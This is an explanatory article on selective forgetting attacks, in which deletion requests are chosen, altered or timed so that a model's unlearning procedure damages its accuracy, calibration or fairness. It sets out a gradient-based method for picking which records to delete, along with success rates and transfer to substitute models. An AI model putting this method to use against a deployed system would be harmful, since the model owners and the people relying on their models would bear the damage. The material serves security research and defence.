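# Selective forgetting attacks: using deletion requests to damage a machine-learning model

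## How a trained model is made to forget

Machine unlearning, or selective forgetting, is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers usually do this because someone has asked them to, often the person the data describe. In a selective forgetting attack, the attacker submits deletion requests that, when fulfilled, damage something the model should have kept, such as its accuracy on a particular photograph or its equal treatment of two groups of people. The attacker does not need to break into the system, because the model's owner does the damage by running its own unlearning procedure. The attack therefore depends closely on how that procedure changes the model.

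### The right to ask

The main legal source of deletion requests is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people require an organisation that controls their personal data to delete it without undue delay. This right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, which *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, gives as data that are no longer necessary, unlawful processing, or withdrawn consent. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a detailed study of selective forgetting attacks, overstates the right by calling it unconditional.

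It is less clear whether the right to erasure covers personal data in a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data regulators, holds that such data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) even when nobody designed the model to produce information about individuals. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Juliussen and colleagues argue Article 17 can support a demand for full retraining, while the French regulator CNIL accepts the very high cost of retraining as a reason to refuse.

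### Why deleting the record is not enough

A database record can be deleted by removing its row, but a neural network does not store each training record separately. During training, the developer's software repeatedly shows the network a small batch of examples, measures its error with a loss function, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). After many thousands of steps, one record may have affected millions of parameters, and ordinary training does not track which changes came from which record.

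Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why nobody can simply undo a record's effect on a trained model. No efficient method measures how a single record changed the parameters of a complex network. Training draws its batches at random and can end in many different sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, so a difference between two models need not come from a difference in their data. Each update also starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced, so a record used early in training affects every later step, including those that use other people's data.

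A model can expose people even after its owner deletes their stored data, because that data still influences the model. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, point to two attacks that can exploit this. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs what a class of examples looks like. In their tests, continuing to train the same network on the remaining data took too long, and the network still leaked information after a large amount of this training.

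Retraining the model from scratch without the deleted data works, but an owner who receives a steady stream of deletion requests would have to run the entire training process over and over.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Write $D$ for the training set. The forget set $D_f$ is the data that a request asks the model to unlearn, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is everything else. Let $A$ be the learning algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is a model trained on all the data, and let $R$ be the unlearning procedure, which takes the data, the trained model and the forget set and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if

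$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \;=_d\; A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where $=_d$ means "has the same probability distribution as". The definition compares distributions because training is random, and two retraining runs on identical data will normally give different parameters. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, note a further choice: one can compare the distribution of the parameters or that of the outputs. Rearranging a network's neurons can leave every output unchanged while the list of parameters looks quite different.

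Approximate unlearning settles for a cheaper update that comes close to the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues use a standard formal version, $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, which requires that for every set $E$ of possible parameter values

$$P\big(R(D, A(D), D_f) \in E\big) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(A(D_r) \in E\big) + \delta.$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. A small $\epsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can be than under retraining, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference in probability. Many methods used in practice have no such bound. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods empirical rather than certified, because only experiments support them.

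The experimental support is weaker than one might hope. The most direct check is to measure the distance between the parameters of the unlearned model and those of a retrained one, which Thudi and colleagues call verification error. An owner who has the retrained model could just use it, so researchers often run a membership inference test instead. Thudi and colleagues compared the two measures on 27 sets of models, each with an original, a retrained and an approximately unlearned version. The correlation between the membership inference test and verification error was −0.29 on one image dataset and −0.02 on another, so passing the test was almost no indication that a model was close to the retrained parameters.

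An imprecise update can leave traces of the forget set or harm the model's performance on the retained data. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) calls these failures under-unlearning and over-unlearning, respectively. Privacy researchers worry mostly about traces, but a selective forgetting attacker wants to harm the model. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because it guarantees only a match with the model trained on $D_r$. If an attacker picks $D_f$ so that $D_r$ is a bad training set, even an exact procedure will produce a bad model.

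### The methods

Full retraining removes the forget set from the training data and trains a new model from scratch with the same settings. The forgetting is exact because the new model is never trained on the removed data, and researchers judge every other method against this one.

SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) speeds up retraining by limiting in advance how far a record's influence can spread. Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions, most simply by majority vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining only its shard's model, which can restart from a checkpoint saved before the record was used. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight requests on a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by under two percentage points.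 Results were much worse on ImageNet, a large image collection, where handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced that drop to about two points. The benefit of sharding disappears when requests reach about three times the number of shards. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) points out that SISA's guarantee also fails against people who choose later deletions after watching the model change.

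Approximate methods start from the existing model and edit it. *First-order* and *second-order* updates, which *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) sets out, both use the gradient of the loss on the forget set, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The first-order update takes a single step in this direction, with a step size that the owner must tune. For a plain deletion, the second-order update is

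$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla \ell(z; \theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the trained parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse turns the gradient into an estimate of how far the best parameters would move without those records. If the request modifies a record instead of deleting it, the owner uses the difference between the gradients of the old and new versions. On a linear model with about 2,000 parameters the calculation takes less than a second. The Hessian grows with the square of the parameter count, though, and the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Deep networks do not meet that condition.

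In *amnesiac unlearning*, from Graves and colleagues, the owner logs which examples were in each training batch and how each batch changed the parameters. When a deletion request arrives, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained any of the forget set. The resulting model differs from one retrained without the forget set. If the owner subtracts the second of three batches, for example, the third batch's change remains, even though it was computed from parameters that the second had already moved. The subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other records in the second batch. Performance drops only slightly when few batches are affected, but the model needs some further training to recover when many are.

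*Unrolling SGD* gets by without the log. Thudi and colleagues expand the whole training run mathematically around the initial parameters $w_0$. To a first approximation the final parameters are $w_0$ minus a sum of gradients, all evaluated at $w_0$, and each record appears in that sum once per pass through the data. To unlearn a record $x^*$, the owner adds its share back:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_0,\, x^*}$$

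Here $w_t$ are the final parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of passes and $b$ is the batch size. The formula leaves out the terms in which the effects of different records multiply. When each batch holds a single record, removing $x^*$ from these terms as well would take about as much computation as training. The error tends to grow with the length of training and with how far the parameters have moved.

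*Relabelling*, also from Graves and colleagues, assigns random wrong labels to the records in the forget set and briefly trains the model on them, which disrupts what it had learned about those records.

*Gradient ascent* reverses training: the owner adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. For a language model this means making the unwanted text less and less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing in the objective brings the process to a halt, and Ren and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to wreck the model's general ability. The usual repair adds a second term,

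$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The retain term can be the ordinary training loss on retained examples. It can also be a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions on them. Either way, the protection is only as good as the sample of retained examples that the owner uses.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) slows gradient ascent down. Its loss, simplified from the form that Ren and colleagues give, is

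$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, E_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

Here $E_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $r$ is the probability that the current model assigns to a text in the forget set divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. Differentiating shows that each example changes the parameters as it would under gradient ascent, but with a weight of $2r^\beta / (1 + r^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, so examples that the model has already unlearned have little further effect on the parameters.

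*SCRUB* is a teacher–student method. In these methods, according to Shafi K. P. and colleagues, a student model selectively copies the original model's knowledge. SCRUB's student starts as a copy of the original, and further training keeps its outputs close to the original's on the retain set and moves them away from the original's on the forget set.

These methods differ in how much a deletion request can influence the resulting model. In full retraining and SISA, the request only selects which data to leave out. Gradient ascent, relabelling and the first- and second-order updates use the content of the forget set directly in their calculations. If the owner runs these calculations on data supplied by the requester instead of its own stored copy, the requester has some control over the direction in which the parameters move.

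### How far anyone uses this

Sources from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that unlearning from model weights is not ready for routine use at scale. Cianfarani and Cohen call the methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments" and say people "may one day" be able to request deletion from a deployed model's weights. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about large production systems. Ren and colleagues list scale and repeated requests among the obstacles for language models. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most unlearning theory covers convex problems with few dimensions, and the accuracy of most methods remains poorly understood.

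Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that many GDPR requirements are not currently technically feasible. There is no standard way to verify that a model has unlearned something, and unlearned models usually perform worse than retrained ones, sometimes much worse as deletions accumulate. Companies also build models on top of one another's, so when one company honours a deletion request, the deletion may never be carried over to models derived from its own. Some researchers have proposed replacing unlearning with filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which are already commonly used to guard against harmful content. Filters don't change the model's parameters, so an attacker can't damage them through a deletion request handled this way.

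Some AI firms advertise that they can remove music from a model after training. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, a trade-press article for musicians, questioned those claims. A controlled Microsoft Research study, presented by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, also gives reason for doubt. In that study, standard tests could indicate successful forgetting, while reworded questions and strategic prompts indicated otherwise. This fits a suspicion that Ren and colleagues discuss, that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it.

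None of these works documents a selective forgetting attack on a live system. Zhao and colleagues attacked first-order, second-order, unrolling-SGD, amnesiac and SISA unlearning on research data: small photographs, handwritten digits, census records, health-survey answers and a synthetic set. Cianfarani and Cohen also experimented on image classification. The public has access to few systems that unlearn data by changing a model's weights, so the lack of reported attacks is poor evidence that a deployed service would withstand one.

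## What counts as a selective forgetting attack

A selective forgetting attack meets three conditions. The attacker submits requests to an unlearning system or interferes with someone else's. The model's owner carries the requests out. The resulting harm affects behaviour or knowledge not openly named in any request. For example, a user might ask a photo service to unlearn forty of their own pictures of buses, chosen so that the updated model will mistake a rival's photograph of a bus for a lorry. Each request looks ordinary, and the rival's photograph appears in none of them.

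Zhao and colleagues, who proposed these attacks as a distinct class, use a narrower definition. Their attacker cannot alter the training data before training or the inputs the model receives afterwards. This rules out an attacker who plants a record to have it deleted later. Planting still fits the wider definition, because the harm appears only when the owner carries out the deletion.

### Harm to something nobody named

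Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, put the condition about harm into mathematical form. Their attacker wants a language model to lose its knowledge of certain entities, such as a brand or a medical concept, without ever asking for their removal:

$$\max_{S \subseteq U,\; S \cap T = \emptyset} \; \sum_{e \in T} \big[\, K(\theta, e) - K(\text{Unlearn}(\theta, S), e) \,\big]$$

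Here $U$ is the set of entities people may ask the owner to remove, $S$ is the set the attacker requests, and $T$ is the set the attacker wants to damage. $K(\theta, e)$ is a score between 0 and 1 that measures the knowledge of entity $e$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. The requirement $S \cap T = \emptyset$ means the attacker never requests the removal of a target. The owner checks only the entities in $S$, so a removal can pass these checks even if the model has also lost its knowledge of an entity in $T$.

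The formula compares the new model with the original one. Cianfarani and Cohen likewise measure a requester's effect as the change in performance from the first model to the current one. Comparing the new model with one retrained without the forget set would not work, because exact unlearning would then never count as harmful. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, point out that a retrained model may perform worse simply because it has less training data.

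### What an attacker can control and know

Attacks can differ in which records the attacker asks to delete, what those records contain and when the requests arrive. Some attackers can name only records they have access to, or only entities on a list that the owner accepts. Jasiorski and colleagues also limit the number of records and the fraction of the data that an attacker can get deleted.

If the owner unlearns from an uploaded copy of a record, the attacker can alter the copy before uploading it. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) introduced an attack of this type, called over-unlearning, against commercial machine-learning services. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to work out which alterations will do damage. An owner can block altered copies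 by comparing their hashes (short digital fingerprints) with those of the original records. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the attacker gets past this check by submitting harmless-looking data whose hashes match those of the training data.

An attacker can also exploit the timing of deletion requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who poses as a normal user of a language model and sends many deletion requests in quick succession. Each request forces another update, and the accumulated updates damage the model far beyond the forget set.

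Researchers usually classify attackers as white-box or black-box according to what they know, but define these terms differently. Zhao and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has complete information about the system, including the model's architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who has no prior knowledge of the model and practises the attack on substitute models. Li and colleagues' black-box attacker can also query the model. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who knows some of the architecture, parameters, algorithms and data.

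Jasiorski and colleagues have a more useful scheme, which separates knowledge of the system from knowledge of the training set. A single scale from black-box to white-box poorly describes the attacker in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, who knows the training data but neither the model nor the unlearning method.

| Power | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Which records the requests name | Only entities that the owner accepts for removal (Li and colleagues) | Any record in the training set (the extreme case in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*) |
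| What the records contain | Exact copies of training data | Altered copies (*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*) or records planted before training |
| When requests arrive | One batch | A stream that the attacker can time or interfere with (*FIT to Forget*; Zhao and colleagues) |
| Knowledge of the model | None, or only its answers to queries | Architecture and parameters |
| Knowledge of the training data | None | The whole training set |

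Liu and colleagues distinguish people who contribute data, people who request deletions and people who query the model, but note that one person may do all three. Someone who can both contribute data and request its deletion can prepare an attack before training begins.

### Static and sequential attacks

In a static attack, the attacker chooses the whole forget set $D_f$ and submits all the malicious requests at once, so their order doesn't matter. The result is a single unlearned model, $\theta_u = R(D, \theta^*, D_f)$, where $\theta^*$ are the original parameters.

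In a sequential attack, the attacker spreads malicious requests over a stream, and the owner updates the model between them. Zhao and colleagues write the request at step $t$ as $u_t = (o_t, z_t, z'_t)$. The instruction $o_t$ is "Delete", "Add" or "Modify", $z_t$ is the existing record and $z'_t$ is the new one. The dataset and the model then change together:

$$D_t = (D_{t-1} \setminus z_t) \cup z'_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = R(D_{t-1}, \theta_t, u_t),$$

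where $z_t$ is empty for an addition and $z'_t$ is empty for a deletion. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. With an approximate method, the same deletions in a different order can therefore lead to a different model.

A sequential attacker need not be adaptive, because they could schedule every deletion request on the first day and never look at the model again. The owner also partly controls which attacks are possible. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that collects requests for a period, unlearns everything together and then publishes the final weights, which leaves no gaps between updates for a sequential attacker to use.

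### Neighbouring attacks

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, and the model is faulty as soon as training ends, without any deletion. An attacker who plants records for later removal also poisons the data, but the trained model can behave normally until the owner honours the deletion request. A selective forgetting attack changes the model rather than the input, whereas in an evasion attack the attacker alters an input, for example by changing a few pixels of an image, so that an unchanged model gets it wrong.

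A model can also forget without a deletion request. Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks, and such models tend to lose earlier skills as they acquire new ones. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) exploited this tendency. They added a pattern too faint to see to images of handwritten digits, gave the images false labels and slipped them into the training data for later tasks. They wanted the model to fail on images from an earlier task that carried the same pattern, and tampering with as little as 1% of the training data was enough to compromise the model. This is not a selective forgetting attack, despite the paper's title, because the damage comes from new training data and the attacker never uses an unlearning system.

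The "Add" instruction in Zhao and colleagues' formula blurs the line between selective forgetting attacks and poisoning, since adding corrupted data to a model's training set is poisoning. An attack made up entirely of additions is better classed as poisoning, even if the owner's unlearning software processes them, because the owner is not removing anything.

Privacy attacks on unlearning are harder to separate, because the attacker may submit exactly the same requests. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who has some data deleted and queries the model before and after. For a record $x$ with correct label $y$, the user computes

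$$\Delta(x, y) = \theta^u(x)_y - \theta^o(x)_y,$$

the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label minus the original model's. Confidence tends to stay steady on records that remain in the training data and to shift more on records the model has never seen. The size of the change therefore helps to reveal whether another person's record is in the retain set.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect retraining does not prevent such leaks. In one example, a service publishes the median of its users' numbers, taking the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. If the numbers are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the service publishes 5. When the person who supplied the 9 has it deleted, the service publishes 3, another user's private number. The paper also constructs a task for which an attacker who controls only a few records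 can recover almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time.

In both cases an attacker uses deletion requests, the owner carries them out, and the victims are people not named in any request. But neither attack damages the model. The published median is still correct, and the classifier may work as well as before. These attackers gain information, whereas a selective forgetting attacker makes the model lose behaviour or knowledge it should have kept.

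### Hard cases

Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a company that trains a language model on novels by members of a Romance Author Guild. Some members are uneasy about this, so the guild holds a vote, and all the members ask for deletion. The company honours the requests through its unlearning system. The members asked for the model to lose only what it learned from their novels, including its ability to imitate them. If it also gets worse at romance fiction by authors outside the guild, the deletions have caused harm beyond what the members requested.

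*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this sort of collective action a "data strike", in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company. A strike by deletion works only to the extent that the law makes companies retrain or delete their models. There is some precedent for this, since in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them.

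Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes against a film recommender by training it without the strikers' ratings. On a dataset of one million ratings, a strike by 30% of users removed about half the benefit of personalised recommendations. Some of that loss fell on the strikers, who got generic recommendations because the system no longer had their ratings, but non-strikers also lost 25.4% of the benefit. On a dataset twenty times larger, they lost only 4.2%, probably because other people's ratings held much of the same information. Strikes can also target a particular group. When half of the horror fans went on strike, recommendations for the other half worsened about seven times as much as for other non-strikers, though both changes were well below 1%.

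A strike meant to cause losses among non-strikers is a selective forgetting attack, because those losses meet the condition about harm. This is true even if the organisers announce their aim in public, since the requests themselves name only the strikers' data. Calling the strike an attack doesn't settle whether it is justified.

A sincere user can do the same damage by accident. Li and colleagues note that ordinary users may have an entity removed without knowing that the model's representation of it overlaps with that of a sensitive entity. When the owner carries out the request, the removal also damages something the request didn't name, as in an attack, but nobody intended harm.

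An intermediary who alters other people's requests, such as a firm that submits them for its customers, meets the definition because the attack still works through requests that the model owner carries out. Zhao and colleagues' sequential attacker, for example, owns no training data but can change someone's "Delete" to a "Modify". This also harms the customer, whose record stays in the training data in a changed form.

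An attack that makes deletion take more computation but does not harm the model is not a selective forgetting attack. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) attacked a method that handles deletions with quick approximate updates. The method keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a threshold, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as an update. The researchers planted slightly altered records whose deletion raised the bound quickly. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, full retraining came after about 8 deletions instead of 132. The model's accuracy before the deletions was 95.4% with or without the planted records.

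Deletion requests can also increase computation without planted records. *IDSISA* (2026) presents a variant of SISA designed to reduce the computation needed for deletion, but under a hostile sequence of deletions, 2 of 8 requests forced the owner to retrain all ten shards. In both examples, the harm is extra computation. Liu and colleagues likewise list slow-down attacks separately from malicious unlearning. The burst of requests in *FIT to Forget* resembles a slow-down attack, but it falls within the definition because it ruins the model's performance.

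### Intent or effect

The guild and the sincere user show that the same requests can be an attack or an accident. Jasiorski and colleagues' framework covers both cases by modeling spontaneous and malicious deletions as an adversary. This is useful to a model's owner, who can't see the requesters' motives and has to repair the model either way.

A definition based on effect alone is too broad, though. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted between 5% and 30% of the training data at random, a fully retrained model lost almost no accuracy, but a SISA model with three shards got steadily worse. If any loss of accuracy were enough, routine deletions from that SISA model would count as an attack. Deletion requests should therefore count as an attack only if someone chose, altered or timed them to cause the harm. The romance guild only wants its members' books out of the model, so it is not an attacker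 under this definition.

Intent also affects how much damage to expect, because an attacker looks for the most harmful requests and a sincere user does not. Cianfarani and Cohen study the requester who does the greatest possible expected damage with a fixed number of deletions. A sincere user with the same number of deletions and the same information can't do more damage on average, so a model owner who can tolerate that much damage doesn't need to know why anyone requests a deletion.

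## One-shot attacks that choose which genuine records to delete

An attacker can damage a model by requesting the deletion of genuine training records. The attacker submits unaltered copies of the records, all at once, and chooses only which ones to delete. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues published a general method for choosing them. Later experiments confirm that the choice matters, but the harm to overall accuracy varies widely with the owner's unlearning method and how the attacker chooses the records.

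### The attacker's optimisation problem

Suppose the attacker can request the deletion of any of $P$ training records, $z_1, \dots, z_P$. Each record has a variable $\omega_p$, which is 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 if not. The attacker also needs a loss function $L_{\text{adv}}$ that is low when the model behaves as they want. To make a model mislabel one photograph, the loss can be the amount by which the attacker's chosen label trails the highest-scoring other label, or zero once it leads. The same set-up covers broader aims, such as moving the model's parameters towards those of a model that treats two groups unequally. The attack is then

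$$\min_{\omega \in \{0,1\}^P} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^u(\omega)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^u(\omega) = R\big(D, \theta^*, \{z_p : \omega_p = 1\}\big).$$

Choosing which records to delete is a two-level problem. The attacker chooses the deletions at the outer level, and the owner's unlearning procedure $R$ turns them into a new model, $\theta^u$, at the inner level. To judge a set of deletions, the attacker must work out what model $R$ would produce. With $P$ records to choose from, there are $2^P$ possible sets, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 records.

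The attacker looks for records whose deletion will change the model's decision. Suppose the model is a single number, the mean of its training data, and it approves an application if that number exceeds 5. The training data are the numbers 1 to 10, so the mean is 5.5 and the model approves. If the attacker may delete two records, the best choice is 9 and 10. The remaining eight numbers have a mean of 4.5, so the retrained model refuses. Deleting two numbers at random leaves the mean at 5.5 on average, but 9 of the 45 possible pairs lower it to 5 or less, so a random choice would still succeed one time in five.

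Now suppose the owner uses the second-order update instead of retraining. The mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the sum of the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. At $\theta^* = 5.5$ the gradient for a record $x$ is $5.5 - x$, and the Hessian of the sum is 10, because each record contributes 1. Deleting 9 and 10 gives

$$5.5 + \frac{(5.5 - 9) + (5.5 - 10)}{10} = 4.7.$$

The estimate misses the true value of 4.5 because the Hessian still includes the two deleted records. Both values lead to a refusal here, but with other deletions the error can change the decision. Deleting 5 and 10, for example, brings a retrained model to exactly 5, which is a refusal, while the second-order update gives 5.1, which is an approval. The attacker therefore has to plan for the procedure the owner runs.

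### Making the choice searchable

In the second-order update, each deleted record adds its own term to the sum. Zhao and colleagues use this to put the attacker's variables straight into the formula:

$$\theta^u(\omega) = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \omega_p\, \nabla \ell(z_p; \theta^*).$$

The variables can still only be 0 or 1, so the attacker can't make a small change and see whether it helps. Zhao and colleagues' solution is to let each $\omega_p$ take any value between 0 and 1, and to replace it in the sum with

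$$s(\omega_p) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\varphi(2\omega_p - 1)\big)}.$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1, and $\varphi$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\varphi = 10$, a record with $\omega_p = 0.4$ has a weight of 0.12 and one with $\omega_p = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.88. Because the whole expression is now smooth, the attacker can calculate how $L_{\text{adv}}$ responds to a small change in each $\omega_p$ and adjust them all together by gradient descent, the same way developers train networks. When the search ends, the attacker requests deletion of every record with $\omega_p \geq 0.5$.

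In the example of the ten numbers, raising the weight on a record $x$ changes the estimated mean at a rate of $(5.5 - x)/10$. The rate is −0.45 for 10, −0.35 for 9 and +0.45 for 1. An attacker who wants a lower mean would therefore raise the weight on 10 fastest and on 9 second fastest. With no limit on deletions, they would also remove 8, 7 and 6. The optimisation problem above doesn't limit deletions, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice has to add a limit.

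The relaxation doesn't guarantee the best possible forget set. An owner can't delete part of a record, so the weights must finally be rounded to 0 or 1, which can undo some of what the search achieved. A steeper sigmoid keeps the weights closer to 0 or 1, but its gradient is near zero away from the middle, which can slow gradient descent. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, its gradients and an estimate of its Hessian, so in this form the attack is white-box.

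Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to requests that modify a record instead of deleting it, and to requests that remove a feature, such as the answers to one survey question. For models that take a weighted sum of their inputs, retraining without a feature is equivalent to retraining with that feature set to zero in every record.

### The 2023 results

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health-survey responses with 21 features each. In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to give a test example one particular wrong label. The researchers compared their method with deleting randomly selected records and ran each experiment ten times. These are the average attack success rates:

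| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Second-order | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| SISA | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Under the four approximate methods, deletions chosen by an attacker who knew the model caused the intended error between 74% and 100% of the time. Random deletions caused it at most 10% of the time.

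SISA's unlearning is exact here, because the attacker submits all the deletion requests at once and cannot adapt them, so the chosen deletions can't have succeeded by exploiting an imprecise update. The SISA results are still harder to interpret than the others, because random deletions also succeeded 47% of the time on Diabetes. Choosing the records raised the success rate there by 27 percentage points, compared with at least 90 under each of the other methods.

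One possible reason is that retraining is random. If the shards' votes on an example are nearly tied, retraining a few shards could change the outcome whichever records the attacker deleted. Another is that each shard's model learns from only part of the data, so losing records affects it more. This would fit the decline Jasiorski and colleagues found in a SISA model after random deletions. Retraining the shards without deleting anything would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues' results include no such control. Some of the 74% is probably due to SISA's own instability. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that choosing which records to delete works against exact unlearning, because random deletions succeeded only 13% of the time there.

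### Which records and victims make the attack easier

An attacker can take all the deletions from the class under attack. Zhao and colleagues did this with 1% to 5% of training samples on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 25% on Diabetes. The attack was more successful with more deletions, but removing a small random portion of the class had little effect. If the percentages refer to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the attacker would have to request the deletion of 500 to 2,500 photographs, more than most individuals would have in a training set. A coordinated group or a firm that handles other people's requests could more plausibly submit that many.

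Deleting a record has less effect when similar records remain. To test this, the researchers grouped each class's training data into clusters, kept either 10% or 50% of the data points, and deleted between two and ten records per cluster. The attack succeeded more often when the clusters held less redundant data. In the ten-number example, if the training data contained ten copies of each number, deleting two of the 10s would lower the mean only from 5.5 to about 5.41, and the model would still approve.

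The damage also spreads beyond the targeted example. After a successful attack on one test example, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the same deletions also worked on the examples most similar to it, in groups of up to 50. The attack succeeded on all 50 for Diabetes with unrolling SGD, and on 85% for CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning. Success rates were lower for groups of randomly selected examples, though Zhao and colleagues still call them impressive. This spread helps an attacker who wants to harm a whole group of people, but it also makes the attack harder to hide, because a model that fails on random examples will probably also do badly on an ordinary accuracy test.

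An attacker who can't see the model can plan the attack on a substitute. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three image-recognition networks, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, by choosing deletions using one design and submitting them to a model of another. The attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, counting any wrong label as success. Deletions chosen for one approximate unlearning method also worked against another, with success rates between 88% and 100% on the Diabetes dataset, even though the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. The researchers think this happens because models trained on the same data have similar boundaries between classes, and the same deletions shift those boundaries in similar ways. Their comparison of unlearning methods did not include SISA.

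In all these experiments, only the attacker makes deletion requests. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that in a large service, malicious requests would mix with those of ordinary users. They suggest this could strengthen an attack, by removing even more of what the model has learned, or disrupt it, but they tested neither possibility.

### Later uses of the same method

The 2023 method has since served other purposes. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, used it to change how confident a model is while leaving its predicted labels alone. They kept the variables between 0 and 1 but found a quicker way to search. For a small update, the change in the attacker's loss is approximately

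$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^u) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \approx \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)^{\top} (\theta^u - \theta^*).$$

The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient of their loss once, at the original model, and look for deletions that move the parameters in the opposite direction. The attacker repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

In these experiments the attacker could delete only the training records most similar to the victim's. The researchers measured the damage by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, with first-order unlearning, calibration error rose from 0.100 to 0.338 under attack and stayed at 0.100 when the researchers deleted random records. The result supports the method but is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share several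 researchers.

Selection variables can also help developers test unlearning. Fan, Liu and colleagues solve a similar two-level problem to find the forget set that is hardest to unlearn. Their outer objective is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set. A low loss means that the model still performs well on data it should have forgotten. A selective forgetting attacker cares about the retained data instead. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, an anonymous paper, criticises existing attacks for requiring the attacker to fix the targets in advance and for handling multiple requests inefficiently.

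### Bad luck can be enough

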